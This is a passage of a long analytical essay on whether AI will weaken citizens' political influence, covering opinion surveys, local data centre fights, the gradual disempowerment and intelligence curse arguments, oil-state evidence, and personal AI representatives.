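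The statements' effects on policy preferences did not seem to last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. If the four groups were about equal in size by then, the margin of error on a comparison between two of them was around five points. The follow-up survey would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect of the pessimistic statement, but could easily have missed an effect half that size. By then, people also had Donald Trump's election victory and the collapse of the German government to think about.

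Nobody has run such a follow-up on trust in democracy, and any effect on that trust may fade at a different speed. In real life, people also encounter more than a single text. A designer might read about AI and layoffs every week and then hear that her own firm is cutting staff. Repetition could sustain her worry or make the news so familiar that she stops reacting to it.

### Who gets the blame?

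What worried people ask politicians to do depends on their explanation of who wins and loses. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 what happens when a company adopts AI. The questions covered profits, prices, product quality, skills, wages, hiring and more. Respondents then chose up to three policies from a list of ten. The researchers sorted them into four groups by their pattern of answers:

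| Group | Share | Expected effects of AI | Policy preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Firms profit, workers lose jobs and pay, and consumers pay more for worse products | More support than Complementers for taxing and regulating AI and cutting immigration |
| Complementers | 33.5% | Workers become more skilled and products improve, but hiring falls | More support than Substituters for education, retraining and restricting trade |
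| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know | Less support than Complementers for restricting trade |
| Skeptics | 12% | Little changes | Least support for most policies |

Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular policies overall. The Substituters' support for immigration cuts is more surprising, because cutting immigration wouldn't stop companies from buying software. Borwein and colleagues suggest that these respondents may see immigrants as extra competition for a shrinking number of jobs. They also point out that populist parties blamed trade and migration for the effects of earlier automation.

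People could feel that they influence collective decisions in general but have no say over AI. Suppose a call-centre worker loses her job to a chatbot and votes for a party that promises to cut immigration. If the party wins and keeps its promise, her vote has helped to change a collective decision, and she may feel more influential than she has in years. But cutting immigration will not stop other call centres from replacing their staff with chatbots.

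Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in the United States in 2020 and for the left-wing New Democrats in Canada in 2021. AI can't have caused much of this, since both elections took place before ChatGPT existed. More plausibly, people's politics shaped what they thought of AI, or their jobs and education shaped both. The pattern may have changed since 2023, because the Trump administration has allied itself closely with the large AI companies.

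### From opinion to elections

By autumn 2026, worry about AI was common in both American parties. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, so many of these people had no obvious party to vote for.

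Data centres gave the worry a more practical focus. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres were a prominent issue in major races before the November midterm elections. Candidates presumably thought the issue could win or lose them votes, but its prominence doesn't show that voters changed what companies built.

Worry about AI may also affect which party people choose. In Britain, Stone found that voters who had left the governing Labour Party since the 2024 election were noticeably more concerned about AI than those who had stayed. Among those who left, people who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, while those who didn't moved to the right-wing populist party Reform. The evidence doesn't establish Stone's conclusion that anxiety about AI "is reshaping the electoral map", because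 Labour had lost between 13 and 24 points in every region, and voters who are angry about rents and hospital waiting lists may also be worried about AI. In the survey, supporters of regulation were more likely to vote than its opponents, which suggests that worried people don't simply drop out of politics.

### Tucson turns down a data centre

The clearest cases of citizens influencing AI are local. In 2025 a developer wanted the city of Tucson, Arizona, to annex 290 acres of desert for Project Blue, a data centre complex linked to Amazon. Hundreds of residents packed public meetings that summer, many worried about water and electricity. On 6 August the city council unanimously rejected the plan. City officials had spent months working on the deal, so public opposition is the most likely reason the council rejected it.

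The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, where the council had no vote, and changed the design to cool the computers with air instead of large amounts of water. Residents had kept the project out of their city and won a concession on water, but they had not stopped it. Opponents in Indianapolis had more success the following month, when Google withdrew plans for a data centre there shortly before a council vote it seemed likely to lose.

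Data centres are unusually easy to oppose. A company has to name a site and often needs permission to build, and people who live nearby know they would be affected. None of this is true of the decision to train a more capable model or to replace a firm's translators with software. A Tucson resident who can keep a data centre out of the city has no comparable way to influence what its computers would be used for, and the company may be able to run the same software in another state.

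### Withdrawal or protest

Distrust alone doesn't determine whether people withdraw or protest. *Political participation in an electoral autocracy*, a study of Hungary, notes in its summary of earlier research that some trust may be necessary for ordinary participation such as voting to seem worthwhile, but that distrust can motivate protest. The sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1968 that people are easiest to mobilise when they both distrust the authorities and believe they can influence them.

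Distrust over AI is already widespread. Besides the British figures, 67% of Americans in a Pew survey did not trust their government to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). If Gamson was right, how people act on that distrust depends largely on whether they think they can change anything. The Verasight figure suggests that most Americans don't. But it concerns AI in general, while Tucson's residents faced one proposal, which seven named people would vote on at a set date. People who feel they have no say over AI in general could still go to a meeting like that one.

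A sense of inevitability can also stop people from acting when nearly all of them want to. Suppose 500 residents oppose a data centre, and each will go to a public meeting about it only if they expect at least 200 others to come. If they all expect a high turnout, all 500 come. If they all believe the project will go ahead whatever they do, each expects the others to stay home and does the same, and the councillors conclude that nobody minds, even though all 500 are still opposed. A developer may therefore be able to avoid protest by persuading residents that the deal is done, without changing their minds about whether it is a good one.

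The University of Vienna's account proposes telling people that AI's effect on work is open and that democratic choices can shape it. The experiments didn't test this proposal, though it sounds sensible, because they compared two predictions about jobs, not two beliefs about whether the future is fixed. To test it, researchers could give everyone the same forecast of job losses, tell a random half that the outcome depends on laws not yet written, and see which half is more willing to write to a politician. The message would also have to be true. It may well be true a week before a council vote, but it would be misleading if the council had already signed a contract.

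## Why might governments stop needing to listen to citizens?

Tucson's residents kept a data centre out of their city because the council had reasons to care what they thought. According to the thesis of gradual disempowerment, AI will remove many such reasons as it replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and people will lose influence step by step, without any sudden takeover. Surveys of political efficacy can neither confirm nor refute the thesis, because it concerns actual influence, which citizens could lose while feeling as influential as ever. The case for it rests on an argument about incentives and a reading of history.

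### What a state needs people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens tolerably well partly because people vote, protest and complain, and partly because a state can't function without them. Citizens do the work that the state taxes, staff its offices, fight in its armies and mostly obey its laws voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may do more than voting to keep governments responsive, and that it is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

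If train drivers strike, the transport minister has to negotiate because commuters can't get to work. Once the trains are automated, she can ignore the drivers until the next election. The drivers can still vote, but they have lost a source of influence that worked between elections and didn't require a majority.

In this argument, AI becomes able to do more of the jobs that the state and the economy now need people for. Governments adopt it because rival states are doing so, because it saves money, and because software doesn't take bribes, build a personal following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. As the state comes to need fewer people, it risks less by ignoring them. Elections may continue, with honest counts, but the winners have less reason to do what voters want. They may also be less able to, if they rely on AI to draft the laws and carry them out. All this can happen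 without anyone planning it, through ordinary decisions such as a minister buying a cheaper system for processing pensions.

### Taxes, soldiers and laws

Most governments raise much of their money by taxing people's work, so they gain when citizens are healthy, skilled and free to start businesses. If AI produces most of a country's income, the government can fund itself by taxing AI companies and gets little return from spending on schools. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from sources such as oil and little from taxing its citizens' work.

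A government also needs people to enforce its decisions. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and some have relatives in the crowds they are told to control. In the Philippines in 1986, troops would not fire on people protesting against Ferdinand Marcos, who fled the country within days. But refusal has to be widespread to work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, and the army sent them in under other commanders.

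Armed drones and AI surveillance would weaken citizens' power to check a ruler, who would need fewer people's cooperation and could break up a protest before it grew. Surveillance is the more advanced of the two. The forum post *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* cites a finding that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance in 2019. The post also notes that autonomous weapons still need supplies, maintenance and organisation. Technicians could therefore refuse to cooperate, as soldiers once did, but there would be fewer of them and they might never see the protesters.

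Laws protect citizens partly because people apply them. A judge can notice that a rule produces an absurd result, and a clerk can overlook a form that arrives a day late. If AI drafts and interprets the law, that discretion shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the law could become so complex that citizens need an AI to tell them what their rights are.

The argument about law is weaker than those about taxes and security. Few people can read a tax code now, and a parliament could tell its AI to write laws in plain language. Discretion has also let officials punish clients they dislike. By contrast, a state that taxes automated production and uses automated weapons needs people less, whatever anyone intends.

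### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument about companies as well as states. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, or because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, through votes or revolt. AI that can do nearly every job would remove the first reason. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI to be a stronger curse because oil runs out, which gives oil states a reason to develop other industries, and extracting it still requires workers.

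Drago and Laine also think a warning sign that the curse is taking hold will be other countries' budgets starting to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies about 30% and 75% of government revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Anyone can check this measure, but Norway is among the most democratic countries, so a budget like Norway's can't be a sign of trouble by itself.

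David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the case more bluntly in an interview published in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us", since freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. Once people contribute little, he argued, countries that give them a meaningful part in government will probably be at a disadvantage to those that don't. A government that wanted to keep listening to its citizens might then feel pressure to stop.

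That last step is doubtful. If AI made a country many times richer, schools and elections would cost a tiny part of its income, and few modern states risk conquest by spending slightly too much on their people. Drago and Laine accept that wealth is one reason states treat people better than before industrialisation, but reply that neither rivalry between states nor human greed has a natural stopping point. This is true, but the continuing pressure could still be too weak to matter.

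### A budget that depends less on wages

Suppose a country's income is 100 units, 60 in wages and 40 in profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. Then AI takes over much of the work, and wages fall to 20 units while total income stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Tax on wages (30%) | 18 | 6 |
| Profits | 40 | 80 |
| Tax on profits (20%) | 8 | 16 |
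| Total revenue | 26 | 22 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 27% |

Workers used to supply more than two-thirds of the revenue and now supply about a quarter. Total revenue has dropped by 4 units, but the government can restore it by raising the tax on profits to 25%, without asking workers for anything more.

Taxing the remaining wages more heavily would not bring the old dependence back. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI, reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of national income:

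(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. If ε is 1, an illustrative value, the ceiling is 37.5% of national income when wages are 60 units out of 100, and 16.7% when they are 20.

Getting its money from elsewhere would make a government less responsive to workers only if paying tax had given them influence in the first place. Employees can't easily withhold income tax, because in many countries their employers deduct it from their wages. Their influence comes from the government's wish to collect more tax next year, which requires them to be productive. That gives the government a good reason to train them and keep them healthy, but a weaker reason to consult them about a new motorway.

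The companies that a government taxes must also be able to do without ordinary citizens as customers. If their customers are mostly households, a government that lets households become poor will lose revenue. Drago and Laine answer that companies could trade mainly with one another, with states and with the very rich. Such an economy is possible but far from the present one. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of national output, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

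A government would stop needing to listen to citizens only if it had no other strong reason to listen, such as fear of losing the next election, and if AI companies' profits did not flow back to citizens who own shares in them. Even then, the companies could constrain it. An oil field cannot be moved, but Irwin and colleagues note that AI companies can avoid tax by moving ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries. A government that relied on a few such companies for most of its budget would listen to them. Citizens would lose influence to those companies, and the state might lose some too.

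### Poorer, or only less important?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as before, or better, but have less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on dividends or payments from the state, while AI systems make most business decisions. | People can't afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. |
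| Culture | Human art thrives, but AI makes most of what people read and watch. | People can't follow the culture around them, and it may work against them. |
| State | Crime falls and services improve, but voting changes little. | The state treats people as a nuisance, under laws they can't understand. |

The budget example can end in either outcome. Suppose AI triples the country's income to 300 units while wages stay at 60. If tax rates don't change, wages would supply 18 of the 66 units of revenue, again 27%. Workers' share of the budget would fall as much as before even though nobody's pay had fallen, and many workers might not notice.

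Surveys might not detect relative disempowerment either. In the British experiment on AI in government, people who read only about its benefits trusted the government more, although they felt a greater loss of control. Someone with a pleasant flat and a doctor who sees her the same day may not much mind that her vote changes little. Drago and Laine object that people should worry about whether any arrangement in which they have no power will last. Her comfort would depend on the continued goodwill of those in power.

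For absolute disempowerment, machines would also have to compete with people for something scarce, and governments would have to let the machines win. Duvenaud thinks a long, comfortable period might come first, with conflict starting only once the machine economy had grown enough to run short of land or energy. He admitted in the interview that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever. A small share of an enormous economy could support everyone, so the case for relative disempowerment is much stronger than the case for absolute disempowerment.

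### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between companies, governments and the public can harm people as easily as protect them. Governments regulate companies, public opinion restrains governments, and customers can leave a company they dislike, so people who lose influence in one area might hope to recover it through another. But the tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

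With AI, the sequence might begin when a company replaces a country's translators with software. The translators can no longer pay their union dues, so their union can no longer afford a lobbyist. The company now has the money to hire several lobbyists to oppose a planned tax on AI. Many voters ask about the tax using a chatbot made by a company that would have to pay it. Parliament drops the plan, and the company keeps more of its profits, which makes it easier to replace the country's accountants the next year.

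A remedy can also move the problem from one area to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages. But people who once funded the government would then depend on it for their rent, which would give it power over them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this makes it more important for the state to serve its citizens, just as its reasons for doing so weaken.

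Duvenaud expects such a system to make politics fiercer. If everyone's only income is a payment from the state, people can get richer only by persuading the government to pay their own group more, and many would become "full-time activists". He thinks governments would respond by restricting protest, which they could do more freely once they no longer needed people to travel to work. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, countered that citizens with endless free time and AI assistants might have more political power than they do today. Duvenaud agreed that they might, and said governments would crack down for that reason.

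Pensioners are some evidence against this prediction, since many already live mainly on state payments and few are full-time activists. Duvenaud also conceded that groups could cooperate to make the total payment larger instead of fighting over shares. The prediction also depends heavily on the argument about soldiers, because a government would need loyal or automated security forces to suppress millions of people.

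The same connections can also spread gains. If voters win a tax on AI and spend the money on independent newspapers, they will be better informed about the next tax. Kulveit and colleagues describe how losses could build on one another, but they don't estimate how strong any of the connections are. As the arithmetic of efficacy and turnout showed, this kind of feedback need not lead to a runaway decline.

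### What oil money does to governments

Rentier states offer the nearest thing to a test of whether governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after accounting for other influences such as Islam, and the pattern was not limited to the Middle East. Exports of other minerals were also linked to authoritarian rule, but farm exports were not. This contrast fits the argument about dependence, because farming employs many people and most of its income goes to private owners rather than the state.

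Ross tested several explanations and found at least limited support for each. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of it. The money also pays for police and soldiers. And growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to make countries democratic. Only the explanation about low taxes closely matches the worry about AI and wages, and not all specialists accept it. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a scholar of the Middle East, who found that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but saw little evidence that taxation had ever led people to demand democracy.

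The best-known challenge is *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo. They argued that comparisons between countries can mislead, because a country may have both oil and a dictator for unrelated reasons. Using data going back to 1800, they in effect compared each country with itself over time and found no sign that oil or minerals made countries less democratic.

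Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran that analysis with the same data and found that each side was partly right. There was no strong evidence of a curse until the 1970s, but since about 1980 countries that produce little or no oil have become democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They attribute the change to a wave of nationalisations outside the West, after which governments kept the oil profits that had mostly gone to a few international companies. Haber and Menaldo had noted that most resource-rich countries became more democratic over time, but Andersen and Ross showed that other countries had democratised further and faster.

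Oil doesn't have the same effect everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports research by Thad Dunning showing that the oil-rich countries of Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. But a later review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, and the evidence since 1980 supports that conclusion.

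These findings complicate the comparison with AI in two ways. First, oil did little political harm when private companies kept the profits. If AI companies keep most of theirs, governments will still need to tax people, and the oil evidence gives no reason to expect those governments to stop listening. Citizens would have more reason to worry about the companies. Second, this research is mostly about whether dictatorships become democracies, while the fear about AI is that existing democracies will stop responding to their voters. Drago and Laine cite a more directly relevant 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

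### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the clearest case of a democracy that found oil and stayed democratic. All its men could vote by 1898 and all its women by 1913, more than fifty years before the first big discovery. It also had honest officials, working courts and a critical press. The government put much of the oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per person, according to Drago and Laine. They warn that few countries have institutions this good and that nobody can build them quickly. But many of the countries where people worry about AI and democracy already have competitive elections and independent courts, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Saudi Arabia.

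Norway is an incomplete guide, though. About 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country still needs its nurses, teachers and engineers. Its institutions have withstood a large independent income, but no country has tested whether institutions like these would hold up if the state hardly needed anyone.

Dictatorships with oil also differ greatly from one another. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong that most Omanis live in abject poverty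 because their state has oil.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt provided hospitals and schools to placate their people. Oman's sultan, for example, was fighting a rebellion when he came to power, and Omanis gained a welfare state but not the power to choose their ruler. Good services are therefore poor evidence of whether a government is responsive. Drago and Laine accept Eibl and Hertog's explanation but doubt that the threat of revolt offers much protection against AI, because a government with good surveillance and autonomous drones would have less to fear from rebels.

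### Did rulers share power because they needed people?

Duvenaud's account of the last few centuries leaves out many people whom the powerful needed but did not listen to. Plantation owners in the American South depended entirely on enslaved workers, who had no vote and no wages. The Gulf monarchies depend on millions of migrant workers, who have almost no political rights. Britain was about a century into its industrial revolution before most of its men could vote. Being needed gives people influence only if they can act together to refuse cooperation. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* makes a similar point when it explains that factories and cities strengthened strikes and unions by bringing workers together. It also acknowledges that scholars have no single accepted theory of what caused democracy.

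Some historical cases support the claim that a state which needs a mass army has to offer something in return. Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article on how competition shapes states, which describes how bronze weapons favoured small elites because bronze was scarce. Iron later allowed rulers to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely. In Britain, parliament gave the vote to nearly all men in February 1918, during a war in which many soldiers were fighting without the right to vote.

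Other explanations for why governments extended the vote have less to do with citizens' usefulness. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that nineteenth-century elites extended it because they feared revolution. Elites could have promised the poor more money, but the poor would not have trusted them to keep paying after the unrest ended. The vote was harder to take back. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that English areas close to the riots of 1830 and 1831 elected more supporters of electoral reform, as this theory predicts.

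In 2004, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed instead that part of the elite wanted a larger electorate. A politician who needs only a few hundred votes can buy them with favours, but one who needs many thousands has to offer something like clean water, which benefits the elite too. Adam Przeworski studied extensions of the vote around the world and concluded in 2009 that poorer men won it mostly through the threat of unrest, and women largely because competing parties wanted their support.

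These theories make different predictions about AI. If governments shared power in return for work and military service, automation removes that reason. If they did so out of fear, that reason lasts as long as people can rebel. If parties were looking for extra votes, AI changes little, because parties will still want to beat each other. Each theory probably explains some countries better than others, so if people lost their economic value, one support for democracy would weaken, but perhaps not the main one.

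Schooling raises a similar problem. After mentioning the need for educated workers and a motivated army, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states had to offer schooling to every child, and a part in politics to most adults, because they depended on their people. They cite two works. One is the political scientist Agustina Paglayan's 2022 article *Education or Indoctrination?*, whose subtitle refers to the "violent origins" of public school systems. The other, judging by its title, is about violent conflict and state strength in sub-Saharan Africa.

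Paglayan argues that governments in Europe and Latin America built mass primary school systems after outbreaks of violence frightened the elite. One of her cases is Chile after its civil war of 1859. The elite hoped that schools would teach children to obey and so make future rebellions less likely. This only loosely supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Rulers did depend on ordinary people, but more for peace than for skilled work. Paglayan also explains the spread of schooling, not of the vote, and a school designed to teach obedience is a poor example of a state serving its people's interests.

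Her account is still relevant to AI, though not in the way Kulveit and colleagues use it. A government that could prevent rebellion through surveillance might no longer want to pay for schools, or it might keep them open and use AI tutors to teach obedience more effectively.

Fear of revolt also explains why Oman's government built hospitals and, if Acemoglu and Robinson are right, much of the expansion of voting rights in Europe. To the extent that rulers made concessions out of fear, control of the army and police matters more than the source of the government's money. A government that got only a quarter of its revenue from workers might still listen to them, as long as it relied on soldiers who could refuse to fire on protesters.

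## Would votes, wealth or personal AI representatives protect citizens' influence?

A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would still have to win their votes. Some citizens would own shares in the companies that had replaced them, and all might have AI systems to argue on their behalf. Critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis think such protections would keep humans in control, but they often mean humanity as a whole, which could stay in control even if most citizens lost their influence.

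### The power to vote

Voters can in principle reverse a trend they dislike. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes that AI agents operate through a new kind of company with a human owner. It responds to the worry that this would speed up disempowerment by arguing that governments can tax the companies' assets and redistribute the money, and that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

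The treatment of pensioners seems to support this argument. Most do little paid work and would be of little use in an army, yet politicians court them. People over 65 made up 29% of the American electorate in 2024, and American policy treats them more generously than it treats families with young children. Still, The Political Quarterly warns against assuming that older people vote as a bloc or that their votes explain every policy that suits them. Strict control of inflation, for example, suited many businesses and owners of capital as well as older people.

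Pensioners also live in states that depend on workers. Those workers have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves, so a government that let pensions collapse would anger the people whose taxes it needs. The example of pensioners shows that one group can stop working and keep its influence, but not that everyone could do so at once.

The American South offers a better comparison of votes with economic usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. Southern employers had relied on Black workers for generations before that, yet those workers had gained very little from their governments as a result. This counts against Kulveit and colleagues' suspicion that being needed economically does more than voting to keep governments responsive. But being needed economically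 had helped African Americans regain the vote. During the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, for instance, Black passengers had some power over the bus company because they were most of its customers.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority while automated processes make the real decisions. In an online exchange, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared such voters to the British king. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century, he wrote. The monarch once had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. Those powers are gone, though the agency still bears the king's title.

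Another participant in the exchange objected that kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I fought parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. This seems right, and it weakens the comparison. A title can outlast the power behind it, but English kings lost that power because rivals with armies took it.

Complexity is more likely than a rival army to threaten voters' influence. Suppose parliament wants to change how an AI system calculates housing benefit. The system applies 4,000 linked rules, and no official can predict what changing one would do. The minister asks the supplier for options, and the supplier uses the same AI to prepare three. Members of parliament can reject all three but can't write an alternative themselves.

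Voters in this position can veto results they can see, such as a cut in their benefits, but have little control over the design. That veto still matters. Australians used theirs when they elected a party that had promised an inquiry into Robodebt. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democratic oversight of the economy already does nothing to reverse the inequality that private power creates. "Nothing" is too strong, given what happened after 1965. A weaker form of the voting objection still holds, which is that votes can probably stop a government from doing something that visibly hurts most people, as long as someone can still carry out the order to stop.

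### Who owns the machines?

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts that AI may end human wages, but not that this would make people poor. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he points out that humans would still own the data centres, factories and software. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If they earn wages, competition should push their pay down to roughly their running costs, because companies can quickly make more systems. If they still earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

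This argument is about humans as a group. Suppose a country of 100 households has a total income of 100 units, 60 from wages and 40 from profits. Every household earns the same wage, but the richest ten own 80% of the capital. Then AI replaces all the workers, and total income stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 0 |
| Profits | 40 | 100 |
| Income of the richest 10 households | 38 | 80 |
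| Income of the other 90 households | 62 | 20 |
| Income of all humans | 100 | 100 |

The bottom row doesn't change, which is Davidson's point, but the row above it falls by two-thirds. If AI also made the country five times richer, the 90 households would have 100 units between them and live better than before. But they would still have only a fifth of the income, and so a much smaller share of the money that pays for campaigns, lobbyists and newspapers.

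Davidson likewise thinks these forces "strongly point towards significant concentration of economic power among humans". He also agrees that states lose a reason to put citizens first once they no longer need citizens' labour. But he doubts that everyone would lose power if AI were aligned, meaning that it did what the people in charge of it wanted. He guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

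The distinction matters for whether humans or machines will control the future. It matters less to a nurse with no shares, who loses most of her influence either way. She might fare slightly better under a few dozen powerful people than under machines, since people can feel shame, quarrel with one another and die. Even so, most citizens have little say in the outcome Davidson considers more likely, so he concedes much of what worries people about democracy.

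Redistribution could prevent that. To bring the 90 households back to 62 units, the government would have to transfer 42 units to them by taxing the richest ten 52.5% of what they receive. This is economically possible, but the 90 would need enough political power to pass the tax and keep it, so the protection that wealth offers them depends on their votes.

Davidson suggests a way to reduce that dependence. The state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, then require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have their own income, which parliament would not need to renew every year.

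Kulveit raised two doubts about relying on investments. One is that it is hard to diversify when the economy is changing so radically, because the new wealth may come from companies that ordinary investors don't hold. In his interview, Duvenaud made a similar point about English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Davidson's answer is that people could have AI invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf noted that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to buy into OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Such restrictions favor the few who are allowed to invest, which makes concentration of wealth more likely.

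Kulveit also objects that property is only as secure as the state's protection of it. Davidson replied, correctly, that this is already true. But someone who lives entirely on dividends and can't go back to work has more to lose if that protection ends than a carpenter today, who can still earn a living if his savings are stolen. Kulveit's argument is stronger here, though it shows only that ownership is a fragile protection, and a fund that belongs to every voter would be harder to raid than one that belongs to a few.

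The two also disagree about whether leaders would keep control of AI. Davidson can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states would lose control of aligned AI. They could ask it what was coming, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands institutions, because nominal leaders often serve an institution more than they direct it. He argues that if a government's AI is loyal to the state in general, officials will end up rubber-stamping its decisions, and that if it is loyal to a president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship.

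Citizens have no say in either of Kulveit's two options. Kulveit doesn't consider a third, in which government AI follows the law, obeys court rulings and refuses illegal orders from anyone, as civil servants are supposed to do now. That would preserve citizens' influence only if they still had some control over the law.

### A loyal AI for every citizen

An AI representative is an AI system that acts loyally for one person. It could read every bill before parliament, tell a bus driver that a change in pension rules would cost her £900 a year, and help her find others in the same position. Davidson thinks many of the problems of overseeing an automated state could be fixed if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests.

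Kulveit replied to this idea in a post, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He asks readers to imagine, for illustration, that people now have 60% of the world's agency (roughly, the ability to pursue goals effectively), while companies and states have 20% each. If everyone gets a personal AI, companies and states will surely get AI too, and they can afford more computing power.

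A formula shows what follows. Let *h* be the number of times AI multiplies people's agency, and *c* the number of times it multiplies that of companies and states. People's share is then

60*h* / (60*h* + 40*c*)

If AI multiplies both by the same amount, people keep their 60%. If it doubles people's agency but makes companies and states five times as effective, their share falls to 120/320, or 37.5%. Everyone can do more than before, but people get their way less often when their interests conflict with those of a company or a state. Without personal AI, *h* would be 1 and people's share would be 23%. Representatives are therefore well worth having even if they don't solve the problem, as Kulveit concludes.

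Companies would gain more from AI than citizens, partly because they have more money. They also rely on human lawyers today, and a customer who sues can sometimes outwit them. She would have less chance with a cheap AI against a much more powerful one. Companies also have trouble getting thousands of employees to share information and work towards the same goal. Kulveit expects AI to reduce that problem more for companies than for citizens, whose AI representatives would each be loyal to someone who wants something different.

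That last point is open to question. One reader replied that representatives could be much better than people at finding allies and striking bargains, which would help citizens most because they are the ones who struggle to organise. Another proposed that the government give everyone an equally powerful AI representative, and that these representatives debate in a kind of parliament as large as the population. That would stop rich citizens from buying better ones, but it would also make citizens rely on the government for the tool they use to hold it to account.

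Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides a little evidence on what happens when representatives are unequal. In it, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled without consulting the employees. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

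The researchers also ran three versions that did not count. In two of them, a random half of the participants had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with the stronger model completed about two more deals each. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

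People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, while people with stronger agents rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model, 17 preferred their results with the stronger one and 11 preferred their results with the weaker one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to the results, so people could not rely on them to make up for a worse model.

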